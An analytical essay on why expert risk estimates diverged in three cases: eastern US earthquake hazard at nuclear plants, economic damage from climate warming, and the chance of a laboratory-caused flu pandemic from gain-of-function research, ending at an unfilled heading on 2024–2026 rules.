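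Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and geologists know little about what causes them there. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for a study and encouraged the power companies to produce their own, which they did through EPRI. Each study estimated the yearly chance that the ground at a plant would shake harder than a given level. Both used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts.

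| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Plant sites | 69 | 56 |
| Who judged where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 individual experts | 6 teams of geoscientists |
| Who judged how strongly the ground would shake | 5 experts, each with a choice of models | A group of analysts who weighted three models |

The results, both published in 1989, differed greatly. The NRC's successor to the Reactor Safety Study estimated that an earthquake would damage the core at Peach Bottom about once in 13,000 years using Livermore's figures and about once in 320,000 years using EPRI's. These are averages over the experts' opinions. The two studies' medians were much closer, usually within a factor of two.

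The gap between averages and medians hints at the cause. If four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800. That is some 20 times higher, and nearly all of the average comes from the fifth expert. Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert similarly expected much stronger shaking than the others, and the results for sites on rock were extremely sensitive to that expert's view.

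The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1996) let its nuclear sites use the medians if they had results from both studies, and recommended Livermore's medians without the fifth expert. These rules made the numbers agree, but leaving out the fifth expert would have been the wrong choice if that expert had seen something the others had missed.

Livermore's questions had also inflated its estimates. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur with the formula log N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. Livermore had asked each expert for the best value and range of a and b. If an expert's best values are a = 3 and b = 1, the formula gives one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 6 or more every 1,000 years. If the expert's ranges allow a = 3.3 and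 b = 0.9, it gives one every two years and one every 126 years. The earthquake record could rule out the two-year rate for magnitude 4 or more, but nobody had asked the experts to check, so the unrealistic rates for large earthquakes stayed in the calculation.

Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how interviewers replaced the questionnaires, showed the experts the earthquake record, and asked them directly how often earthquakes of two particular sizes occurred. The experts' preferred values barely changed, but their ranges narrowed considerably. The revision also used new research on ground motion. The average estimate for shaking at a fifth of the force of gravity (0.2g) fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site, and most of the gap with EPRI closed.

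### Experts as evaluators

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis review. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), stated that no study had fully explained the gap. One substantive difference was that some of EPRI's teams had assumed no earthquakes above magnitude 5 in the zone around certain plants. But the two computer programs gave similar answers when analysts fed them the same inputs, and the committee concluded that such gaps came mainly from how studies handled their experts.

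Its main remedy was to separate the roles that an expert can play. A proponent argues for one model. An evaluator weighs all the models that the evidence can support, including those of rivals. The committee wanted panel members to work as evaluators, and to speak as proponents only when they had to explain a model to the others. The work then proceeds in two stages:

- Each expert assesses the whole range of data and models and gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty.
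- Each expert then describes what the wider community of informed scientists believes, including how much support each view has.

The committee needed the experts to agree only on a fair description of their disagreement about the science. In its trial workshops on ground motion, experts chose different models when they had to pick one, but gave very similar answers when asked to divide weight among all of them.

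A facilitator runs the discussions, looks for disagreements that come from misunderstanding, and takes responsibility for the final result. The facilitator aims to give every expert equal weight but is not required to. Suppose one member of a panel of five backs a single model and refuses to consider others. Equal weighting would give that view 20%, but if nobody else in a wider community of nine held it, its fair share would be 11%. The facilitator may reduce its weight, though not simply because the view is unusual. Unlike some other methods, the procedure does not score experts on their past accuracy.

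The committee also wanted outside reviewers involved from the start, so they could correct a study while it was under way. The Lewis review had complained of poor peer review 19 years earlier. In the National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel that reviewed the committee's report noted that most of the effort in such a study would go into handling uncertainty.

The procedure has four levels, from a small study by one analyst to a full panel with a facilitator. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) draws on experience in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. It gives more detail on the third level, in which a small team does the evaluation itself under continuous review, and explains when to replace or revise an old study. Experts must now cover the range of "technically defensible interpretations",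 so even a common view has to hold up against the evidence.

### Tests against recorded earthquakes

An estimate can be wrong even when experts agree on how uncertain it is. On 23 August 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 struck Virginia, about 18 kilometres from the North Anna nuclear plant. The shaking at the plant peaked at about 0.26g, roughly twice the 0.12g that engineers had designed its structures built on rock to withstand. Both reactors shut down safely and suffered no serious damage.

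Livermore's revised estimates can be roughly checked against later earthquakes. The first five sites in Sobel's alphabetical tables have an average yearly chance of about 1 in 7,000 of shaking above 0.15g. If they are typical, one of the 69 sites should exceed that level about once a century. North Anna did so 18 years after the revision, and the revised estimates imply about a 16% chance of at least one such event by then. The original estimates were 5 to 30 times higher, at least for slightly stronger shaking, which would imply one event every 3 to 20 years. North Anna appears to be the only case since 1989, so the record is evidence against the upper end of the original estimates. It is not yet enough to tell whether the revised ones are accurate or somewhat too low.

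Later work moved the estimates up again. According to Power Magazine, a new model of earthquake sources, based on records from 1568 to 2008, replaced the 1980s models in 2012, and the NRC expected it to show that shaking of a given strength was more likely. After Fukushima, the NRC had plants compare their designs with estimates from new studies that followed the committee's procedure, to find out which plants needed a new risk assessment.

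The procedure has also produced estimates that few scientists believed. A study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned site of a nuclear waste store, used the most elaborate level of the committee's approach. For events expected once in 100 million years, it estimated shaking so violent that many seismologists thought it physically impossible. The experts had described their uncertainty with curves that had no upper limit, and the ends of those curves determined the estimates at such low probabilities. Geologists found independent evidence in precariously balanced boulders on nearby hillsides, which had stood for thousands of years and which strong shaking would have toppled.

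## Why did natural scientists and economists differ about tenfold on climate damage?

Nobody can yet check estimates of the damage from 3°C of global warming against real events, as engineers could with their earthquake estimates, because the world has not warmed that much since economic records began. In the early 1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked experts from several fields how much warming would cost. The natural scientists' average estimate was about nine times the mainstream economists' for 3°C of warming, and about ten times for 6°C. Surveys of AI forecasts found no gap close to this size between fields.

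### Nineteen experts

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, reported the views of 19 people, including himself. He asked how much warming would reduce world output. Eighteen gave a best guess and low and high estimates. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, later printed the individual answers and the averages for each group.

| Group | People | Loss from 3°C by 2090 | Loss from 6°C by 2090 |
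|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 13 at most | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Everyone | 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The numbers of people in the first two rows come from matching the averages to individual answers. The natural scientists' averages fit two respondents, who put the loss from 3°C at 21% and 5%. The environmental economists' averages fit three, who answered 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Without the person who said 21%, the natural scientists' figure would be 5%, and the gap with mainstream economists would be about threefold. Without the person who said 16.3%, the environmental economists would average 1.7%, almost the same as the mainstream economists' average. Groups this small are poor evidence about whole disciplines.

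The survey's third natural scientist refused to give figures and marvelled that economists could turn "a single global number" for temperature into an estimate of economic harm. Critics of single probabilities for AI catastrophe make a similar objection. Because of the refusal, the survey's average left out one of its three natural scientists on the question that worried them most.

Optimists and pessimists about climate damage mostly agreed that a bad surprise was more likely than a good one. In 27 of the 36 sets of low, middle and high damage estimates that Roughgarden and Schneider examined, the high estimate was further from the middle one than the low estimate was.

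### Adaptation, abrupt change and harm outside markets

The economists expected people to adapt. In a 1991 article, Nordhaus had sorted the sectors of the American economy by their exposure to the climate and judged that warming would have a negligible effect on about 87% of the economy, including manufacturing, finance and government. Farming and forestry were exposed but produced only a small share of income. One respondent to his survey said it would take "a very sharp pencil" to see the difference that climate change made.

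The natural scientists worried more about abrupt changes, such as a shift in ocean currents or monsoons, to which past experience of adaptation might not apply. Nordhaus asked separately about a calamity, defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world output. Eight economists from outside environmental economics rated the potential for this at about one-thirtieth of the natural scientists' estimate. Patt (1997), in *Economists and Ecologists*, gave the example of natural scientists foreseeing the spread of tropical diseases while economists foresaw farms in Siberia.

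The third source of the gap was harm that has no market price. Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, which record what people buy and sell. One economist told Nordhaus, "I don't care about ants except for drugs", meaning that a species mattered only if it was useful. Another respondent answered that losing genetic diversity could make tropical countries substantially poorer. (A separate quarrel broke out in 1995 over the monetary value of lives.)

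These disagreements are of different kinds, and research can settle only some of them.

| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does warming reduce output in factories and offices? | Cause | Records of what happens when the same place has hotter years |
| How much warming would make ocean currents or ice sheets change abruptly? | Cause and forecast | Climate research, or waiting |
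| Does losing a species matter if nobody would have paid to keep it? | Value | No measurement |
| How much should a loss in 2090 count against a cost today? | Value | No measurement |

Few of the disagreements between natural scientists and economists about climate damage concern present facts. Two experts could agree on how much of American output comes from farms and still disagree about what a failed monsoon would do to India.

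People could also describe the same loss in different ways. If income per person grows by 1.5% a year from 1994 to 2090, it reaches about 4.2 times its starting level, and a 13% loss would reduce that to 3.6 times. An economist who compares 2090 with 1994 sees people who are far richer even on the natural scientists' figure, while an ecologist who compares it with a stable climate sees an enormous loss. Patt thought such differences in the point of reference explained part of the dispute. However, the average doesn't show who bears the loss, and the calculation assumes that warming doesn't interrupt growth.

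### From damage estimates to a carbon tax

The gap mattered because Nordhaus had built a model, DICE, to calculate how much the world should spend on cutting emissions. In the model, economic activity produces greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and warming reduces output. The optimal carbon tax makes emitters reduce emissions until cutting another ton would cost more than the damage it would prevent.

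Much therefore depends on the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. Nordhaus started from a measured loss of 0.25% of American income for 3°C, raised it to 1% to allow for what he could not measure, and then to 1.33% for the world as a whole. He assumed that damage grows with the square of the temperature rise T:

Loss of output = 1.33% × (T/3)²

The formula gives losses of 1.33% at 3°C and 5.32% at 6°C, well below the averages across all survey respondents. Roughgarden and Schneider replaced it with the experts' estimates. They fitted a probability curve to each person's low, middle and high estimates and combined the 18 curves with equal weight. They then drew losses for 3°C and 6°C at random from the combined curves and fitted a new damage function through the two points. With losses of 3.6% and 10.4%, for example, the function is 0.67% × T^1.53. They ran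 the model with 1,000 such functions.

| Optimal tax in 1995, per ton of carbon (1990 dollars) | |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's original model | $5.24 |
| Median of the 1,000 runs | $22.85 |
| Mean of the runs | $40.42 |
| 95th percentile | $193.29 |

The median is more than four times Nordhaus's original tax, although nearly a quarter of the runs gave a tax below his. Only about a third of the rise in the mean came from the experts' higher average damage. The rest arose because very high damage raises the tax in the model much more than very low damage can reduce it, since the tax starts at $5 and cannot fall by more than that.

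Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, was one of the 19 people Nordhaus surveyed, so he was not a neutral judge of whose estimates deserved attention. But the calculation gave natural scientists no extra weight. When he and Roughgarden used only the natural scientists' middle estimates, the tax was about six times the original.

They also tested a value judgement, the rate at which the model discounts the welfare of later generations. Halving the original rate of 3% a year raised the optimal cuts in emissions by more than replacing the experts' middle damage estimates with their high ones. So natural scientists and economists could have agreed on every damage estimate and still wanted very different policies.

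### What the average hides

Of the 18 respondents, 15 expected 3°C of warming to cause a loss of 3% or less and three expected 5% or more, so none expected 3.6%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, still plotted 3.6% in its 2014 report as a single estimate alongside others.

When experts fall into opposed camps, their average also depends heavily on who was invited. Natural scientists gave only two of the 18 answers, or 11% of the weight. Giving the three groups equal weight raises the average from 3.6% to 7.0%. Nordhaus later used a "trimmed" mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest answers. This removes both natural scientists and lowers the average to about 1.8%. The same survey therefore supports 1.8%, 3.6% or 7.0%, depending on how the answers are averaged. The earthquake studies had the same problem with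 their fifth expert.

The larger problem with reporting only the average is that it can lead to poor decisions. Suppose one camp expects a loss of 1.5% and the other 13%, and a government thinks each is equally likely to be right. If it hears only the average, about 7%, it will prepare for a loss that neither camp expects. Knowing both figures would let it fund research into which is closer, or treat emission cuts as insurance against the higher loss.

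Some specialists in decision analysis therefore advise against combining experts who hold different basic assumptions. Roughgarden and Schneider acknowledged this advice but combined the answers anyway because the groups were small, and warned that the result was not a consensus. Their method pooled each person's whole range, so it preserved the disagreement better than a single average would. It implied a more than 10% chance that 3°C of warming would cost over a tenth of world output, and a 4% chance that 6°C would halve it.

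### Keen's criticism and the economists' replies

The sharpest criticism of the economists came from another economist, Steve Keen of University College London. In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), he and colleagues including the climate scientist Timothy Lenton argued that three mistakes had made the estimates far too low.

- Economists assumed that warming would not affect indoor work. Eleven of the 18 studies that the IPCC cited in 2014 used Nordhaus's approach of counting only exposed industries. But floods and fires damage factories too, and factories need workers, power and materials.
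- Some studies compared rich and poor places with different climates today and used the result to predict the effect of warming over time. Alaska and Maryland have similar incomes despite very different temperatures, but Alaska can buy grain from Iowa. The world as a whole has no unaffected neighbour to buy from.
- Nordhaus cited Lenton's research as evidence that no critical tipping point, or threshold for abrupt change, lay within 300 years unless warming reached 3°C. Lenton's figure of 300 years was the time an ice sheet would take to melt once it had passed its threshold, and he thought some thresholds might be close.

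The third criticism is the most damaging, because Lenton was in a good position to say what his own paper meant. But the critics were wrong to report that scientists in the 1994 survey expected 30 times as much economic damage as economists did. Nordhaus had used that ratio to compare the two groups' estimates of the potential for a calamity. Their average loss estimates differed by a factor of about nine.

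Richard Tol, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's 2014 chapter on the subject, defended the comparison between places. He pointed out that Iowa and Florida are also about equally rich, and concluded, "Climate is not a primary driver of income." That is a fair reason to doubt that temperature alone determines wealth, but it doesn't show what happens when the climate changes faster than farms and cities can adapt. Nordhaus did include some abrupt change in his estimate. He gave a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation a 0.6% chance under 3°C of warming, and that small chance accounted for about half of his estimated damage. The disagreement is largely about how probable such events are.

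Other economists accepted part of the criticism. Pindyck (2018) wrote in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* that the damage functions lacked a clear basis in theory or evidence. Several newer studies followed the same economies through hotter and cooler years instead of comparing places. From such data, Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated that unchecked warming would cost 23% of world income by 2100, while another study's estimate was about 7%. Keen and colleagues replied that these studies still assume the future will resemble the past fifty years, which leaves out tipping points.

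### Who moved

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, asked natural scientists and economists the same questions in 2016. He emailed 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change and received usable answers from about 9% of them. He asked for the most likely loss of world output if governments took no further action, and told respondents to include indirect effects such as illness, social unrest and damage to ecosystems.

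| Average answer | Economists (113) | Climate scientists (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely loss in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Implied cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide | $174 | $316 |

The two groups' estimates for 2066 differ by a factor of less than one and a half, compared with about nine in 1994. Opinions within each profession varied much more, with individual answers for 2066 ranging from 2% to 30%. The order of the two groups was also uncertain. When Pindyck fitted one curve to each group's answers instead of one to each person's, two of his three formulas produced a cost from the economists' answers at least as high as the cost from the climate scientists'.

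Other surveys gave similar results. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. In a larger survey, the institute (2021) received answers from 738 of the 2,169 economists it invited, and 74% of those who replied wanted "immediate and drastic action". According to PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, they were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier.

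Most of the change appears to have been in the economists' estimates, since the climate scientists' 12% is close to the natural scientists' 13% in 1994. But the surveys differed in both their respondents and their questions. Nordhaus specified the amount of warming, while Pindyck left respondents to judge it. Most of Nordhaus's economists worked outside environmental economics, while those in the later surveys were chosen because they studied the climate, so training or self-selection may account for some of the apparent shift. Pindyck also told respondents to count indirect harm, which may have removed part of the old disagreement by settling what counted as damage.

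Climate scientists still distrust the economic models. *Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026), a report by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker, drew on the judgement of more than 60 climate scientists. They thought the models understated damage by relying on global average temperature and smooth change, when much of the harm comes from local extremes and from failures that spread between regions. The report did not survey economists, so it is not evidence that the two professions have diverged again. Net Zero Investor noted that the scientists were reluctant to comment outside their discipline, which is a problem for any forum that needs both kinds of knowledge.

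### Recent estimates and a retraction

The most alarming recent estimate proved unreliable. An April 2024 study in *Nature* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research predicted a 19% loss of world income within 26 years and implied a 62% loss of output by 2100, about three times earlier estimates. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that critics traced much of the difference to faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan. Christof Schötz argued that the study also understated its uncertainty because it treated economically linked regions as independent.

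The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Their revised figure was 17%, with a wider range, and Schötz said the revision had not resolved his objection. They planned to submit a new version for review, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). By then a network of central banks had built the original into its scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

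Without Uzbekistan's data, the retracted study's damage estimate for 2100 falls to about 20%, roughly the level of earlier work. That is still five times what the mainstream economists in 1994 expected from 6°C of warming.

Other recent estimates are also in dispute. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) alleged major errors in a 2025 *Nature* paper that blamed 111 fossil fuel companies for $28 trillion in losses, and called for its retraction. The journal had not retracted it when he wrote. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner's working paper *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026) reported that most projections overlook differences in warming between seasons, and that including them raises the estimated damage by about 16%.

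Roughgarden and Schneider wrote that the world could find out whose opinions were more credible by "performing the experiment" of substantial warming. Even then the answer would be unclear, because economists would have to estimate what output would have been without the warming. A 13% loss by 2090 would mean growth slowed by about 0.15 percentage points a year from 1994, and a 1.5% loss would mean it slowed by less than 0.02. Ordinary booms and recessions change growth by far more than either, so if the damage arrives gradually, statisticians may need decades of data to tell the two forecasts apart. An abrupt change like those the natural scientists feared would be much easier to recognise.

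## Why did estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic differ so widely?

Two estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident in gain-of-function research will start a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million, though they appeared six weeks apart in the same journal. By comparison, natural scientists and economists differed about tenfold over climate damage. Gain-of-function research here means experiments that aim, or are likely, to make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. Both sides started from the same accident records, so the gap between their estimates comes from how they used those records.

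### How the dispute began

In 2011 two teams, led by the virologists Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections but did not pass easily between people, and the teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Supporters expected the results to help health agencies spot dangerous strains early. Critics feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory or that the papers would help somebody make a weapon.

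*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016) describes what followed. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended leaving the methods out of the published papers, then approved revised versions, which appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work from January 2012 to February 2013. Unlike the pause before Asilomar, this one did not lead to rules that both sides accepted. Accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories revived the argument in 2014. That October, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

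### The two estimates, factor by factor

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how one might calculate the risk. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a centre for health security in Baltimore. Their calculation for flu has three factors:

- **Infection of a worker.** American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
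- **Onward spread.** Simple models put the chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
- **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If the new virus killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, the toll would be between 2 million and 1.4 billion.

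The figure of 2 million looks like a mistake. The lowest inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected and a 1% death rate) give about 17 million deaths, which also fits the article's lower limit of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They noted, for example, that it might be too high because many laboratories doing this work take extra precautions, or too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was.

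Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). He calculated the risk for his own laboratory, where ten people had access, and concluded that an infection there would spread to anyone else far less often than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
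| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 million to 1.4 billion | No figure, but he called theirs unrealistic | |

The estimates differ most in the probability they give to onward spread. Fouchier took his critics' range of 5% to 60% and divided it by 20,000. The next table shows each reduction he made and the objections in Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

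| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and his laboratory had only ten staff | About 14-fold | Nobody has shown that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Airtight cabinets, trained staff, work in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3-fold | Many workers in the original record were already vaccinated |
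| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5-fold | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100-fold | Probably 5- to 8-fold at best |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | The number is arbitrary, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| The virus had adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | The experiments were meant to show what might happen in people |

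Fouchier did give reasons for both of his hundredfold reductions. Quarantine, for example, would cut a worker's contacts over five days from about 100 to at most one. But he multiplied the reductions together as if the safeguards failed independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure takes no drugs and doesn't quarantine, so one missed exposure defeats both safeguards. The Lewis review had criticised the 1975 reactor study for handling such common-cause failures badly.

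If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine can reduce the overall chance of spread by little more than tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. Fouchier assumed they would reduce it 10,000-fold. Replacing his assumption with a tenfold reduction makes a pandemic about 1,000 times more likely, or once in 33 million years, which is still a tiny risk for one laboratory. Using his critics' infection rate as well would raise the chance to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 17,000 a year, a little below their own range.

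Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that all three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) happened because staff sent out material they wrongly believed was harmless. Good equipment in the sending laboratory does not protect people in the receiving laboratory, who don't know the material is dangerous.

Both estimates understate the real uncertainty. The top of each range is about twelve times the bottom, and all of that spread comes from the same input, which ranges from 5% to 60%. Every other number in the two calculations of pandemic risk is a single value. Ranges this narrow cannot both be well judged when they are 40 million times apart.

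### What the accident record can show

Fouchier noted that ten years of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, which is evidence against the higher of Lipsitch and Inglesby's two infection rates. That rate came from a US government institute that had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a paper from March 2026, 14 laboratories were working on airborne bird flu in 2017. If that many had worked for ten years with only three full-time staff each, there would have been about four infections at the higher rate.

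The clean record is much weaker evidence against the rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, because at that rate 140 laboratory-years would pass without an infection about three times in four. The record also depends on workers noticing and reporting infections, and Lipsitch and Inglesby thought under-reporting was normal.

Infections at other laboratories show that onward spread is possible. The 2026 paper lists SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. But none of the 11 infections that American laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010 passed to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Those 11 cases provide little evidence about a flu virus because none of them involved a virus.

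A small risk per laboratory also adds up over many laboratories and years. For 14 laboratories over ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies a 1% to 13% chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier's estimate still implies almost none.

### Virologists on one side, epidemiologists on the other

Many of the best-known defenders of the research were virologists. In 2013, 22 of them wrote to *Science* and *Nature* to announce their interest in similar work on H7N9, another bird flu virus (Klotz and Sylvester 2014, *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*). The critics included epidemiologists such as Lipsitch and specialists in biosecurity and arms control such as Inglesby and Lynn Klotz.

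Training could explain part of the disagreement. Virologists know the routines that prevent accidents, while epidemiologists study what happens after an infection gets out. But virologists also had more at stake. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field with European and American funding and held a patent on a related technique. The influence of their field is therefore hard to separate from that of their funding. No one has surveyed the two fields to compare them, so the evidence comes only from people who chose to speak.

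Some of those people don't fit the pattern. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, was among the most persistent critics. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who chaired the advisory board when it reviewed Fouchier's paper, said he could not think of a more frightening organism. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has since become a sharp critic of American restrictions on the research.

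According to *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015), the two camps also disagreed about which accidents counted as evidence. Fouchier thought the CDC accidents were irrelevant because they infected no one, involved other germs, or happened in ordinary laboratories. His critics thought the accidents showed how safety procedures fail in general, so they had a long record of relevant accidents where Fouchier had almost none.

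### The American review of 2014 to 2017

The pause was supposed to give the government time to settle the question. The advisory board led the effort with help from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

At the first Academies meeting, in December 2014, Lipsitch presented his calculation and Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Fouchier published his own estimate the following month.

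The NIH then commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the risks and benefits, mainly to measure how much riskier work on modified viruses was than work on natural ones. The firm calculated the risk of accidents, assessed theft and misuse more roughly, and assessed the benefits separately. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results to the advisory board in January 2016, after eight months' work.

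That made the choice of natural virus important. Casagrande discussed with the Academies whether to use the 1918 pandemic flu strain for comparison. Almost any modified strain adds little risk compared with the 1918 virus, which killed tens of millions of people, but the same strain adds a great deal compared with a bird virus that hardly spreads among people.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* later used the study to estimate an absolute risk, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind would start a pandemic. It put the risk from misuse at about the same level. These figures are for the whole country, so if ten laboratories did the work, each would have a 0.0002% to 0.01% chance per year of causing a pandemic by accident. The top of that range only reaches the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but even the lowest figure per laboratory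 is tens of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's.

Both sides might have accepted a report from Gryphon Scientific, a firm with no laboratory of its own, but critics had little time to examine it. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to review a thousand pages and commented on only one chapter. The NIH, which commissioned the report, had also funded some of the disputed research.

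Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, wrote the ethics paper for the review, also for the NIH. He proposed eight considerations, four of them about the research itself: how important its question is, whether its benefits are likely to outweigh its risks, whether a safer study would do as well, and whether people could control an accident. The others are fairness to those who bear the risk, democratic decision-making, the quality of the evidence, and acceptance by other countries. A study could do better or worse on each, so he placed research on a spectrum instead of dividing it into acceptable and forbidden.

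The second Academies meeting, in March 2016, discussed the advisory board's draft recommendations. In its final advice that May, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that these should go through a further review before the government funded them. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause that December.

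### Why the two sides did not converge

The review gave officials a rule they could apply, but it did not bring Lipsitch and Fouchier closer to agreeing on the risk. One reason is that the data they needed did not exist. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, called for the research on laboratory accidents that their own study at Gryphon had lacked. Nobody had measured how much airtight cabinets or working in pairs reduce infections, so Fouchier had to guess their effect. His critics could point out that he was guessing, but they had no measurements to use instead.

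The two sides were also answering different questions. Fouchier calculated the risk from one well-equipped laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby were concerned that laboratories in several countries might take up the same kind of research, some with weaker safeguards. The research could therefore be too dangerous to encourage even if Fouchier's laboratory was very safe. He ended his letter by asking any laboratory that took part to match his conditions, which is a demanding requirement if few can.

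Third, estimates of both the risks and the benefits depended on how well ferrets represent people. Fouchier argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had earlier described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They added that if ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are also a poor way to predict pandemics. Fouchier replied that an animal model can teach researchers how airborne spread works without predicting what a given virus will do in humans. That is reasonable, but it supports the research more as basic science than as a way to predict pandemics.

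The two sides also disagreed about how to count benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to compare the research with whatever else the same money could buy, such as better surveillance or vaccines. Its defenders thought it offered knowledge that no other experiment could. Rozell pointed out that both sides argued from the fact that scientists could not yet predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. Critics therefore saw little practical use in the results, while supporters saw a gap in knowledge that the research might fill.

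Rozell expected a single risk study to fail for such reasons. He also showed why the expected death toll is a poor basis for agreement. A 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death have the same expected toll, but few people would treat them alike. He thought the most promising approach was to design experiments that could not start a pandemic. At the 2014 meeting, Kawaoka accepted that safer methods could replace some of the research.

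The design of the review did not help to reconcile the estimates. Officials asked a contractor for a study and an advisory board for a policy. The main opponents took part as advocates, whereas the earthquake committee had wanted its experts to act as evaluators. No stage required Lipsitch and Fouchier to go through the seven reductions together and record what each would accept. Doing so might not have produced agreement, but it would have shown officials that the dispute depended heavily on how often a worker fails to notice an exposure.

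### From the 2024 rules to the 2026 ban

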